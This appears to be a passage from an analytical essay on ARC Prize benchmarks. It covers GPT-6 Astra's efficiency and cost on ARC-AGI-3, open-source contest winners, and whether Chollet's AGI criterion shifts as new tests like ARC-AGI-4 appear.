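ARC Prize scored efficiency because it expected that AI would need many more actions than people even once it began to finish the games. In its September report on GPT-6 Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize said that it had expected this and that the results were the opposite. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

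The report keeps part of the old idea. Brute-force methods still need far too many actions, and a model that hasn't understood a game struggles. But once a frontier model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The report therefore admits that a specific, published expectation was partly wrong, and few of the other critics' statements in these two years are as direct or specific.

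Human testers still cost far less than Astra. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or at least $170 per game, since the semi-private set could have included at most 110 of the 135 games. Under Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, this higher cost does not count against the model, as was also true of o3.

In February 2026, before ARC-AGI-3 launched, Chollet wrote that he thought models would take "about one year" to saturate it, according to a reader who quoted his post on Hacker News. He added that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted the test directly "like they did for ARC-2". Two months earlier, ARC Prize had written that it couldn't tell whether companies had targeted ARC-2 directly.

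Saturation took a little over five months from the launch. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet described progress as twice as fast as he had predicted, which fits those dates, and brought forward his forecast for AGI. He could instead have said that OpenAI had trained for the test. His remark in February gave him grounds to ask whether it had, since 25 games were public and a developer could have built many more like them. ARC Prize's report on Astra does not discuss this possibility and calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization", which may be too generous for a test whose designers had recently warned about overfitting to a format.

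### Open models and the need for new ideas

ARC Prize had promised in December 2024 to keep running its contest until someone produced an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%. It kept this target when commercial models passed it, and four teams reached it in 2026. Faisal reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. In the separate contest for ARC-AGI-3, the leading team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so these results are in some ways more surprising than those of the commercial models.

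In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still required new scientific ideas. One of the contest's top entries suggests that engineering may be enough for both. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. It runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight language model, inside the software of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices, such as compressing the model and speeding up its output, rather than to any single component. Those choices sound like engineering, although the language model's developers may have had new ideas that they didn't disclose.

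The design is close to what Chollet had been recommending since 2019. Several copies of the model write programs that transform the grids, run them on the demonstrations and revise them, and another step inspects the results. Because the programs are code, the computer executes them exactly, an advantage Chollet had found missing in o3. For ARC-AGI-3, the system tests guesses about the rules with short series of actions and records in files which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. The model's parameters stay fixed during play, and Chollet had once thought that a network with fixed parameters couldn't adapt to new tasks.

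Chollet was less right about what the neural part would contribute. In his plan, it supplied intuition to a search engine that did the main work. In Frieder's system, the language model writes the programs, selects what to test and interprets the failures. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a symbolic program with no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the demonstrations and solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each. That score is remarkable for the price and more than four times the released o3's score on the semi-private tasks, but far below 91%.

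### Whether Chollet moved the goalposts

A member of the forum FutureTimeline made the complaint most directly in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, predicting that when models passed ARC-AGI-3, Chollet would say that companies had gamed the test and would release ARC-AGI-4, and that this might go on for 25 years. Another member replied that Chollet had never pretended otherwise, because the plan was to keep making tests until one measured reasoning properly. After GPT-6 Astra, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, made a similar complaint about independent critics in general, with Marcus as its main example.

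The forum member was right about ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027. But Chollet brought his AGI forecast forward after Astra's result, which suggests he didn't think the company had merely gamed the test.

Chollet had also given a reason for making further tests. In December 2024 he wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, and ARC Prize adopted this as its definition when it launched ARC-AGI-2. By that definition, a harder test is a way to check whether such tasks still exist, not a replacement for an earlier standard. ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that beating it would not prove AGI, so Knoop was not adding a new condition when he wrote in September 2026 that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

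The timing of the criterion is less reassuring, because Chollet published it with o3's result, after a model had passed the first test. It was consistent with what he had told Patel in June, but nobody could have used it to score o3 in advance. It also can't be met by passing any test, since a pass shows only that one kind of task has stopped being hard, and a single new task that models fail keeps the gap open. In practice, the people who make such tasks also decide whether they exist.

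The verdict also depends on which tasks count. ARC-AGI-3 contains only games with fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. If physical tasks count, the gap is plainly still open. Nearly everyone can clear a dinner table, but LeCun said in the debate with Brown that no robot could.

ARC-AGI-4 will strain the criterion more than its predecessors did. In September 2026, with ARC-AGI-3 already solved, ARC Prize was still exploring what its next test should measure, and mentioned open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. According to Faisal, it has settled on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. It said that recent proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, show AI working exhaustively through problems people have already formalised.

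Such a gap may well exist, but invention is not obviously easy for ordinary people. The test will continue the project Chollet described in 2024 if ARC Prize can find tasks in which untrained members of the public regularly come up with new ideas and models don't. If only exceptional people can do the tasks, ARC Prize will have replaced his criterion with a much more demanding one, and should say so before the first scores come in.
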